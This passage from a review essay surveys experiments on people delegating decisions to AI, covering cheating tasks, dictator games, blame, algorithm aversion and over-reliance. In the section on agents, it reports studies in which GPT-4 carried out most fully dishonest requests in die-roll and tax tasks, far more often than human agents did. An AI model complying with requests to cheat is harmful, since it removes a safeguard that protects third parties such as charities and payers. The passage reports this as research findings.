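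In one of their studies, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose whether to delegate. They expected more people to do so when the instructions left room for deniability. The chance to cheat without saying so changed what delegators asked for, but about half of participants delegated whatever form the instructions took. This counts against the idea that people seek out machines as moral cover, at least for a dull task worth a few cents.

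The only identifiable victims in the die-roll task are the experimenters who pay. In a later study's tax game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income. The Red Cross received 35% of the income they declared, so each undeclared dollar cost the charity 35 cents. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent or for a language model. They intended the human to declare 85.0% of their income and the model to declare 82.9%. The difference is statistically significant but costs the Red Cross less than one cent per dollar earned. In the same comparison with the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues found no significant difference between the instructions for humans and those for machines.

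The agents differed much more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models tested are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But the comparison suggests that third parties lose a safeguard when an AI replaces an employee, because some employees refuse dishonest instructions. Losing that safeguard can increase the harm to others even if the delegator is no more selfish than before.

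In most of these cases the machine did what the delegator wanted, so the losses came from intent rather than error. This evidence is indirect, because over-delegation concerns errors. It is relevant because delegating may change how much weight people give to other people's losses, which the model in the last section treated as fixed. If delegating reduces that weight, it weakens the concern that would otherwise limit delegation. Delegation seems to change the weight people give to harm from deliberate cheating, but no experiment has measured whether it does the same for accidental harm.

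Participants in the language-model studies were also somewhat reluctant to delegate. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, come closest to isolating responsibility as a motive. Participants in a dictator game divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, though this made the experiment much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave significantly less than the others. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT under the same procedure.

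Delegating took these participants extra time, so they can't have done it to save effort. More generous people were more likely to involve the AI, as were those who held it more responsible for the transfer. This fits if generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more guilt to shift onto the AI. It also makes it harder to attribute the low transfers to who chose to delegate, because generous people would normally give more. Some participants may still have decided to keep most of the money first and then used the AI as an excuse. As with the die rolls, the AI could not have made a mistake.

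### When people hold back or act more generously

In an earlier study, *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found the opposite of what Hüholt and Szech found. People were hesitant to delegate tasks that affect third parties to a machine, and impartial observers judged those who did so rather critically. The task was mathematical, and people rarely expect a machine to fail at mathematics. Neither doubts about the machine's usefulness nor a lack of trust in it explained the hesitation, so Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people dislike using machines in moral matters as such. If the participants' caution reduced the third party's expected payment, their algorithm aversion cost a stranger money. The third-party prediction, by contrast, implies that people give up control too easily when the consequences fall on a stranger.

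The two results may differ because one task was a calculation with a right answer and the other was a choice between two charities, which has none. A person who has worked out a calculation may feel obliged to stand by the answer, whereas many people would be glad to avoid choosing between charities. Timing may also matter, because Gogoll and Uhl published before chatbots became widespread. Hüholt and Szech mention the popularity of ChatGPT as a possible reason for sincere trust in AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the same task with people who use AI every day.

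More recent evidence also conflicts with Tontrup and Sprigman's result. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis are running a preregistered set of experiments, planned for 3,200 participants, on four games in which self-interest and the interests of others can diverge. Participants play for themselves, have to delegate to an AI, or choose whether to delegate. Their research centre, RC Trust (2026), reported the first results in July. When people acted through an AI, they made more generous choices in the dictator game but cooperated less in the other three games (the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift Game).

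The dictator game result is close to a direct contradiction, because the recipient bears the whole cost of a selfish choice and delegation still made people kinder. One difference is that Terrucha and Köbis had participants set a policy for the agent in advance, through rules, goals, training data or a prompt, whereas in Tontrup and Sprigman's design ChatGPT merely passed on a payment. Setting a policy might prompt people to think about what is fair, although the same kinds of instructions led to more cheating in the die-roll task. The drop in cooperation in the other games is hard to attribute to selfishness alone. A player in the Stag Hunt loses out by cooperating with a partner who doesn't, so holding back may be a precaution.

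Delegation can also help people stick to a cooperative plan. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), participants played a game in which a group must build up a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Some of them picked one of five simple agents to play for them, such as one that never contributed, one that always gave the same amount, or one that responded to what others gave. Cooperation rose with delegation, even though these participants could only watch once they had chosen an agent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, attributes such effects to commitment, because a player who has delegated can't change course in anger at what the others do. That explanation does not apply to the dictator game, where the recipient makes no moves that could anger the player. Participants in the collective-risk game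 also shared in the loss if the group failed, so their cooperation was partly self-protection.

Terrucha and Köbis also found that participants in all four games were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing for themselves. The cost explanation predicts this, since these delegators were responding to their own payoffs. But the finding is about how often people delegate, and it provides little evidence about whether they delegate too much.

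### Whether an AI takes the blame

Delegators can shift responsibility to ease their conscience or protect their reputation. Nobody could punish anyone in Hüholt and Szech's experiments, so conscience is the more likely motive. Blame from other people is more closely related to the cost share, because it can lead to lost customers, dismissal or a lawsuit.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, measured this kind of blame in money. Their 149 participants each solved ten picture puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was a fellow participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in the room and showed participants a chart of its results. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's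 pay by up to 40 units (€4).

After a failure, people gave an average of 8.53 units to someone who had relied on their own answers and 12.96 units to someone who had relied on the algorithm. With a human delegate, the gap was much smaller (7.29 against 8.26) and not significant. The average adjustment was positive even after failures, so less punishment here means a larger tip. The evidence for leniency is thin because the gap in the machine group is only just significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues tested the two gaps separately, not whether one was larger than the other.

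Participants may not have foreseen the leniency, and they did not exploit it. In the machine group 56.2% delegated, compared with 46.1% in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Those who thought they had made many errors were the most likely to delegate, as people who care about the third party should be. The delegate was about as good as the average participant, so roughly half of the participants could expect it to do better than they had, and roughly half delegated.

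However, the participants had already solved the puzzles when they made this decision, so delegating saved them no work. When effort is zero, the model in the last section predicts that even a delegator who cares only slightly about the third party will pick whichever answers are more likely to be right. The experiment found little sign that participants were tempted to avoid blame, but it could not test whether people save themselves work even when doing so leaves someone else worse off.

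Research on people who work alongside an AI suggests that its involvement may do little to protect them from blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, gave about 1,800 people descriptions of a two-member team that processes bank loans and makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The descriptions did not reveal which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, and assigned the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a human colleague. The effect was about as large for a filing error that made another team work some overtime as for falsified financial information.

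Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by how autonomous people think an AI is. People believe it can do only what its makers and users have set it to do, so they hold the human more responsible, as the one who could have acted otherwise. Participants reasoned this way even about themselves. In one study, they assigned themselves 55.6 points of the responsibility when they imagined being on a team with an AI, compared with 45.3 when they imagined a human colleague. They assigned 64.1 points to another person teamed with an AI.

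The apparent conflict between these findings and Feier and colleagues' may come partly from their different comparisons. Feier and colleagues compared a person who handed the task to a machine with one who did it alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. An AI might reduce the blame on a person who would otherwise carry all of it, but by less than a human colleague would. Its effect would then fall between those of the die and the human delegate in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. But Feier and colleagues found no significant relief from delegating to a human, so this doesn't fully reconcile the two sets of results. Nyilasy and colleagues also relied on imagined cases in which nobody chose to delegate and no money changed hands.

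The division of labour probably matters too. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had participants judge cases in which a human and an AI jointly caused a harmful hack. When the AI had moderate agency, participants put more of the blame on whichever of the two did the hacking. By that standard, a manager who lets an AI agent act alone would receive less blame than one who acts on its advice. By contrast, *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) found that people who made a dictator-game decision jointly with a machine felt no less responsible or guilty than people who made it with another human.

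Delegators can respond only to the blame they expect. Bartling and Fischbacher's players clearly expected the punishment to fall on a human delegate. Blame is harder to predict when the delegate is a machine, because observers don't seem to have settled on how to assign it. Companies that learn from experience that customers forgive an algorithm's mistakes could behave differently from students who face the situation once.

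### The comparisons still missing

A person who only wants to be rid of a decision would hand it to an AI whether the AI is good or bad. To test whether people do this, researchers would have to vary the AI's accuracy, which these experiments rarely do. Hüholt and Szech deliberately withheld all information about the AI's quality. Feier and colleagues disclosed the AI's quality but kept it at the level of a typical participant. Someone who delegates for a bad reason may still pick the better decision-maker, which leaves the third party better off.

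The experiments also seldom compare a loss to the delegator with an equal loss to someone else. Steffel and colleagues did, but with human delegates. Surveys and scenario studies have made similar comparisons for AI. In the experiments with real consequences, though, the decision usually affects either other people alone, as with the donations, or both the participant and someone else, as in the dictator game. When a participant lets an AI choose between two charities, we can't tell whether they would also have let it choose between two prizes for themselves.

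The experiments also largely leave out checking, so they do not reproduce the bookkeeper's temptation to leave a client's tax return unchecked. Hüholt and Szech's participants could not check, because those who delegated never learned the outcome. Participants in the other experiments had little reason to check a task that took a few minutes and paid a few dollars at most.

A modest change to Feier and colleagues' design would supply much of the missing evidence. Participants would choose whether to delegate before solving the puzzles, so that delegating saved them the work, and half of them would play for their own bonus instead of a stranger's. The average participant in the original experiment got 5.8 puzzles out of ten right. If someone who can expect to get seven right delegates to an algorithm that gets 5.8, they lower the chance of a bonus by 12 percentage points to save up to five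 minutes. If people did this more often with a stranger's bonus than with their own, and both groups held the same beliefs about the algorithm, the result would directly support the third-party prediction.

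## Surveys and scenario studies that vary the stakes or the person affected

Hypothetical scenarios make it easy to compare a loss to the delegator with an equal loss to someone else, because nobody actually loses anything. Researchers describe a decision, ask people whether they would give it to an AI or a human, and change one detail between groups. They can increase the possible loss to test whether people hold back more as the stakes rise, or change who would suffer it to test whether people are more careful with their own affairs than with a stranger's. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, one bookkeeper might refuse to let an AI prepare any tax return that carries a large penalty, whoever would pay it, while another might let it prepare every client's return, large or small, but never their own.

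### Higher stakes and better algorithms

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that making a task seem more objective increases people's use of algorithms for it. They ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 people in total, and two field studies that reached more than 56,000. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann explain in *Let the Machine Decide* that consumers tend to believe machines lack intuition and emotion, so they expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that people approach with either. This belief about ability makes the effect of stakes hard to isolate, because tasks such as medical diagnosis and film recommendation differ both in their stakes and in how well people expect an algorithm to do them.

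In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) varied the setting but kept the odds of success the same. Each of 143 German students played a businessperson choosing between human experts and a specialised computer program to provide a service to customers. Participants knew that the experts succeeded 60% of the time and the program 70%. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, whatever the service was.

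| Service | Average rating of how serious the decision is (0–10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54.2% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52.0% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45.5% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 60.9% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 75.0% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76.0% |

For the three services where failure would be most serious, 50.7% of participants chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% for the other three. Participants who chose the experts gave up an average of €0.40 and raised the customers' risk of failure from 30% to 40%. Filiz and colleagues call this pattern the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people avoid the better option most often where failure would do the most harm. Subjectivity is unlikely to explain the pattern, since matchmaking is probably the most subjective of the six tasks and three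 quarters of participants chose the algorithm for it.

The stakes that varied here were other people's. The instructions, given in an earlier working paper, *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), told participants to rate how serious the decision was for their customers before choosing. Someone who thought only of the €4 would have picked the algorithm every time. Participants therefore seem to have responded to losses that would fall on imaginary customers, although their response left those customers worse off.

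The six services also differ in complexity and familiarity, so Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues repeated the test with a single task in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (2026). They asked 150 students to choose, on behalf of a large company, between a management consultant who succeeds 60% of the time and a computer program that succeeds 70% of the time. Students earned €1 if their choice succeeded. The share choosing the consultant was 17.3% when failure would reduce the company's profits only minimally and 30.7% when failure could threaten the company's existence.

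That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and it came entirely from the 99 business students. In that group, the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5% to 36.2%. Among the other 51 students it fell slightly, from 7 out of 23 to 6 out of 28. Perhaps business students took the threat to the company more seriously, but with groups this small the split could also be due to chance. The 2023 paper by Filiz and colleagues also cites a scenario study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the size of the harm from an algorithm's error, such as wrongly denying somebody a loan, made no difference to aversion. An effect of stakes is plausible, but the evidence is not very strong.

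The participants in these studies under-delegated, turning down a system they knew to be better than the alternative. The restraint prediction is about people holding back from an AI that isn't reliable enough, so even a firmly established effect here would not confirm it. To test it, researchers would have to make the algorithm less successful than the expert but quicker or cheaper, and see whether fewer people choose it as the possible loss grows. People who avoid a good algorithm in a serious case may well avoid a bad one too, but these studies didn't test that.

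The results are more directly relevant to the willingness brake. Some reluctance to use the algorithm remained even when it outperformed the human, and this reluctance was probably greater for grave decisions, as it should be if the brake exists. But the brake was weak, since about half of the participants chose the algorithm for even the gravest services when it had a ten-percentage-point advantage.

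### Deciding for oneself and for others

The clearest sign that people guard their own interests more closely than other people's comes from medicine. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. This resistance appeared in both real and hypothetical choices, but they report that it disappeared when the AI would treat someone other than the participant.

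Longoni and colleagues attribute this result, which appears to support the third-party prediction, to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is unusual about oneself. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and it disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised. According to *Notes on Longoni et al (2019)*, a reader's summary of the paper, resistance also appeared when the other patient was unique, and vanished only for an "average person". If so, participants were judging how well the AI would suit the patient, and who would suffer from an error mattered little. A doctor with the same belief might over-delegate the care of patients who seem typical, but would do so because they misjudged the AI's reliability.

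Better performance can also outweigh resistance to medical AI. Critics pointed out that participants preferred the AI when they knew it performed better than the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and that this resistance is one consideration among several.

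*Decoding decision delegation to artificial intelligence* (Freisinger and Schneider, 2024) combined experiments with interviews to study surrogate decisions, which people make on behalf of others. An earlier conference version, *Only a Coward hides behind AI?*, reports that participants were less willing to delegate a layoff decision to an AI when deciding for others than when they were not, the opposite of the third-party prediction. People who imagined being affected by the layoffs did not generally prefer a human to make the decision.

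In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested whether people are more likely to hand a decision to an algorithm when it means bad news for someone else. They asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to predict the performance of ten imaginary employees. One group's predictions would determine promotions, and the other's would determine dismissals. Participants could use an algorithm's predictions instead of their own, and the two were about equally accurate. Of those deciding dismissals, 25% delegated, compared with 21% of those deciding promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

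Participants' knowledge of the algorithm's errors mattered more. Fifteen percent of those who had first watched it make ten predictions delegated, compared with 30% of those who had not. Confidence in the algorithm's forecasts was also closely associated with delegation, but Maasland and Weißmüller measured it after the choice, so some participants may have been justifying what they had done. The responsibility-shifting explanation fits these results poorly, while beliefs about reliability seem to matter a good deal.

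Some studies compare people who make a decision with people affected by it. Utz, Wolfers and Göritz had 1,127 German adults imagine being in one of these roles in several scenarios. The role mattered only in the most morally charged scenario, the allocation of ventilators to Covid-19 patients, where those who imagined being affected liked the algorithm less than those who imagined deciding. By contrast, *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), a laboratory experiment on redistributing income, found that over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm as the decision-maker. People affected by a decision therefore don't always object to a machine making it. Their preferences help determine whether delegation wrongs them, but aren't evidence of how careful a delegator would be.

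In 2023, a master's student ran an experiment that, unusually, varied both the stakes and the person affected. The student asked 384 people in the UK how much of their own or somebody else's savings they would put into an imaginary investment, then offered them advice from an AI or a human adviser. Participants took more risk with the other person's savings, investing 39% of them compared with 28% of their own. However, neither the stakes nor the owner of the money affected how closely they followed the AI's advice. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the figure it suggested, compared with 61% for a human adviser.

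This student project used no real money, and the advice was always close to the participant's own figure, so following it never risked much. Still, it suggests that people can be careless with someone else's money without delegating more of the decision to an AI. No larger study in this group repeats the full design. The comparisons give the third-party prediction little support, because the medical result has another explanation, the layoff result is the opposite of what was predicted, and the student experiment found no difference.

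### What people say they do

Surveys of actual use suggest less restraint, although they are cruder measures. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a 2026 poll of 836 UK retail investors by the research firm Opinium. It found that 54% had used AI to get investment information and 43% would use it when deciding where to invest.

The lower figure for deciding fits the restraint prediction, because the investor's own money is at risk. But the two questions cover different activities that are hard to separate. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two funds and then buys the one it favours may count this as getting information. An investor who would use AI when deciding may also check everything it says. So the poll can't show that investors delegate more than they would admit, or that they delegate too much.

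Survey results on decisions about other people's jobs contrast sharply with the scenario studies. The website ResumeTemplates.com surveyed 1,000 US managers in July 2026 for *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026). All had direct reports, worked at companies with more than 500 employees and used AI at work. Of these managers, 59% used AI to help decide layoffs. Two in five had let it make a layoff decision with no human review, and 17% did so often or all the time. The trade publication HR Dive reports that 31% of managers who used AI for layoffs had it consider frequent sick days or medical leave, and 14% had it consider age.

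If those answers are accurate, many managers let AI make decisions that could take away someone's livelihood, with no check for mistakes or illegal discrimination. There are good reasons to doubt the answers. The company that ran the survey sells to job seekers and benefits from alarming headlines, and its sample excluded managers who don't use AI. It also seems unlikely that one manager in six lays people off often enough to let an AI do it "often". Even accurate answers would not show that managers are more careless with other people's jobs than with their own, because the survey has no comparable question about decisions that affect the managers themselves.

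A better-controlled survey suggests that thinking about other people's losses can make managers more cautious. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated topic. According to the abstract, information about displacement reduced managers' intention to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a short video. Concern for their staff may explain this, but managers may also have feared for their own jobs. The survey also measured intentions, which managers reported minutes after watching the video and without pressure from above to cut costs.

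### Why imagined decisions may overstate restraint

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) is the most direct test of the gap between stated and actual willingness, because it offered the same choice with and without real money. In the first experiment, 211 people in the UK imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option promised a return of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the investor or transferred the money automatically. In the second, 210 people had the same options for investing £1 that the researchers gave them.

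In the imagined version, participants slightly preferred an option that left them the final say. With real money, the final say made no detectable difference, while the promised return mattered about as much as before. People may therefore give up the final say, and with it the ability to stop a bad investment, more readily in practice than they say they would. But the real £1 was a gift and far less than a tenth of anyone's monthly income, so participants may have cared less about control because they had less to lose.

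In the first two experiments, participants showed no general preference for the human. In a third, imagined experiment on online dating, they slightly preferred the human, and having the final say mattered more to them than the accuracy of the match. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) likewise found that participants evaluating answers to economic questions had no systematic preference for human ones. People seem to want more control over some parts of their lives than others, and money may not be the part they most want to control.

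Schaap and Bosse also cite earlier research in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it. But imaginary stakes can't explain all of the reluctance, because Longoni and colleagues found resistance in real choices too. The students in both of Filiz and colleagues' experiments also gave up a very small amount of real money to avoid the algorithm.

Because respondents don't face a real loss, their answers could be biased in either direction. Someone who only imagines losing their savings doesn't feel the fear that might stop them from delegating, so a scenario could understate restraint. It could also overstate restraint, because saying that a human should decide a grave matter sounds responsible and has no consequences for the respondent. Hüholt and Szech's participants delegated slightly more to the AI when the donations were real, which suggests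 that a real decision can also add a burden that people want to escape.

Leaving out effort has a more predictable effect, which is that people will usually report more restraint about delegating than they show in practice. In the model of AI advice described earlier, a delegator accepts a less accurate AI to save work, but most scenarios offer no work to save. Choosing a doctor over a program takes one click, with no waiting list or fee, and keeping a decision for oneself often means ticking another box. A bookkeeper can truthfully answer in a survey that every client's return deserves a check, because answering doesn't require doing the $10 of work on each of forty returns that the AI would save in the office.

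The student experiment found that participants followed the AI equally closely with their own and other people's savings. This is weak evidence against the third-party prediction because the participants had nothing to gain from being careless. Without such a gain, a study can miss a difference between how delegators treat their own losses and other people's, as Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment could have.

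## Experiments in which the decider pays for mistakes

In most of the scenario studies, participants lost nothing by being careless. Other experiments pay people for correct answers, fine them for wrong ones, or tell them they will be held accountable for the result. If the delegator's cost share matters, these measures should make people more careful about accepting an AI's answers. But these experiments usually compare people who have something to lose with people who don't, and a mistake hurts nobody else in either group. They can therefore show whether a personal stake makes people careful, but not whether concern for a third party would work as well.

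### Paying for correct answers and revealing mistakes

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short explanation.

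In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those who had it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and then followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%.

Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender", but it is less clearly over-delegation. The chatbot was right about as often as participants were on their own, so people who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones lost little by following it. Across both kinds of question, participants with the chatbot got about 51% right, more than those without it. In Guo and colleagues' terms, most of the loss was discrimination loss, because people followed the AI on the wrong occasions.

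The third experiment tested whether people become more discerning when they have a reason to be. All 450 online participants had access to the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which they had to answer alone. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. The other group received no bonus and no feedback.

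| Result | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed the AI's right answers after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the AI's wrong answers after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Participants with payment and feedback rejected wrong answers more than twice as often and followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers they had asked for.

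When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, accuracy also fell below what people managed without AI, by about 12 percentage points in the unpaid group (from 42.4% to 30.7%) and about 19 in the paid group (from 64.2% to 45.5%). The figures without AI come from a single question per person, so the difference between the two drops may not mean much, but there is no sign that the incentives made the drop smaller.

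This design can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, because the same people received both. Payment increases what a mistake costs the participant. Feedback shows that the chatbot makes mistakes, which could correct someone's misjudgment of its reliability even with no money at stake. It also shows people that the questions are trickier than they look, which may be partly why the group did so much better even on the question without AI. Under the cost explanation, the improvement came from the payment, and under its main rival, it came from the feedback. To find out which is right, researchers would need two more groups, one with payment alone and one with feedback alone.

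In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave made independent thinking harder by giving some participants only 30 seconds per question. Under the model of AI advice described earlier, people should accept more advice when it is harder to check. But participants with the time limit used the chatbot on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for those without the limit, and followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3% against 74.6%). They answered fewer questions correctly, but not because they relied on the AI more. Asking the chatbot also takes time, so the limit may have made both thinking independently and using the chatbot harder.

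### Payment on its own

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the financial incentives separately. They asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could always say they didn't know. In one experiment with 812 people, some gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing.

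Participants with money at stake were somewhat more careful. They asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those with no money at stake. They also got 17% of answers right, compared with 10%, but participants with money at stake and no AI got 33% right. In a second experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the stakes before every question, and the results were similar. With money at stake, participants declined to answer 8% of the time if they had the AI and 41% of the time if they didn't.

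In the first of these experiments, participants who could use AI and had money at stake got 17% of the questions right and declined only 2%. That is an average loss of more than 6 cents per question, when they could have declined every question and lost nothing. Declining also takes less effort than asking an AI and copying its answer, so they were not being careless to save work.

Participants' beliefs explain the losses better. Their average confidence was 73.5, and if we read this as a percentage chance of being right, answering had an expected gain of nearly 5 cents. They were willing to risk their own money because they misjudged the AI's reliability. Their trust in the AI was not unreasonable in general, since Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions on which this model fails, and several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. But their willingness to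 take the risk contradicts the restraint prediction, at least for very small losses.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on an AI assistant among people rating examples. On the examples where the model was wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters without the assistant from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters with the assistant still did significantly worse than those without it.

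Financial incentives can even increase reliance on an algorithm. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), almost 1,500 people estimated prices with an algorithm's advice, and those with financial incentives relied on it more than those with fixed pay. Greiner and colleagues contrast this with experiments from 1986 and 1990, in which incentives seemed to encourage people to put in unproductive effort of their own instead of using a helpful algorithm.

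Payment rewards correct answers however people reach them, which may partly explain these opposite results. A bookkeeper who trusts the AI's arithmetic more than their own may use it more when they have to pay the penalties for errors themselves. This is good judgment if the AI is more accurate than the bookkeeper, but otherwise the larger personal stake makes over-delegation worse.

### Paying for independent work

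Holstein and colleagues left the total on offer unchanged and varied what people had to do to earn it. Their 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each one, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or work it out alone. There were three payment schemes, with 60 people in each and a maximum payout of £1.80:

- The standard scheme paid 6p for every correct answer.
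- The fixed bonus paid 3p for every correct answer and another 3p if the participant had chosen to work alone.
- The targeted bonus also paid 3p for every correct answer, and another 6p for correct independent work, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer without trying the task themselves:

| Type of image | Standard | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
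|---|---|---|---|
| Humans more accurate than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Humans and AI about equally accurate | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| AI more accurate than humans | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |

Accepting the AI's answer is overreliance only where people are more accurate than the AI. On those images, the bonuses reduced acceptance by 7 to 9 percentage points. Most of the overall drop in acceptance came from images where the AI was at least as accurate as people, so participants gave up a lot of useful help. Under the standard scheme, they had already chosen to work alone on nearly four in five of the images where people were more accurate, perhaps because they could see how confident the AI was.

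Participants also faked some of the independent work. With the fixed bonus, 45.4% of supposedly independent answers matched the AI's recommendation, compared with 17.3% under the standard scheme and 31.8% with the targeted bonus. Some matches must be honest agreement, but participants said they chose to solve images on which they agreed with the AI in order to collect the bonus. Similarly, if an employer rewarded staff for checking an AI's work, they could record checks they hadn't really done.

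Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% under the standard scheme, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to detect with 60 people per group. The significance seems to depend on how the analysis weights participants. The targeted bonus raised accuracy more on images where humans had the advantage, from 49.9% to 57.3%, though even this is uncertain with so few people. The fall in reliance is much larger, and the small sample doesn't make it uncertain.

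The experiment provides only indirect evidence about the cost share. Participants who accepted a wrong answer lost the chance to earn 6p under the standard scheme but only 3p under the bonus schemes. They still accepted fewer answers under the bonus schemes, so they were responding to the reward for working alone and not to a larger loss from mistakes. This fits the idea that people over-delegate to save effort, but it doesn't show that a delegator who had to pay more for errors would check more.

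### Having to answer for the result

A delegator who loses no money from a bad decision may still have to justify it to a boss, a client or a regulator. Researchers interested in automation bias studied this kind of accountability in aviation long before chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

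In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, eighty students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The students with the aid knew that it sometimes failed and that their instruments were always right. On six occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. On six others it failed to announce an event, and they missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for the students without the aid.

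These students underestimated the aid. They thought its directions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Overestimating an aid's reliability therefore can't explain all uncritical acceptance. The students had several things to watch at once, so they may not have looked at the gauges. They also did better with the aid than without it, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events instead of 84. Using it was therefore sensible, though they should have checked it more.

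In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability using a similar flight simulation. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors with the automation. Accountability for response times or for keeping the aircraft on target did not have this effect. A delegator's personal stake may do little to reduce errors if it depends on something other than accuracy or overall performance. For example, judging a bookkeeper only by how many tax returns they finish gives them no extra reason to check the returns.

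Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often. Perhaps the pilots who already felt responsible checked regardless of what the experimenters told them. Careful pilots may also be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

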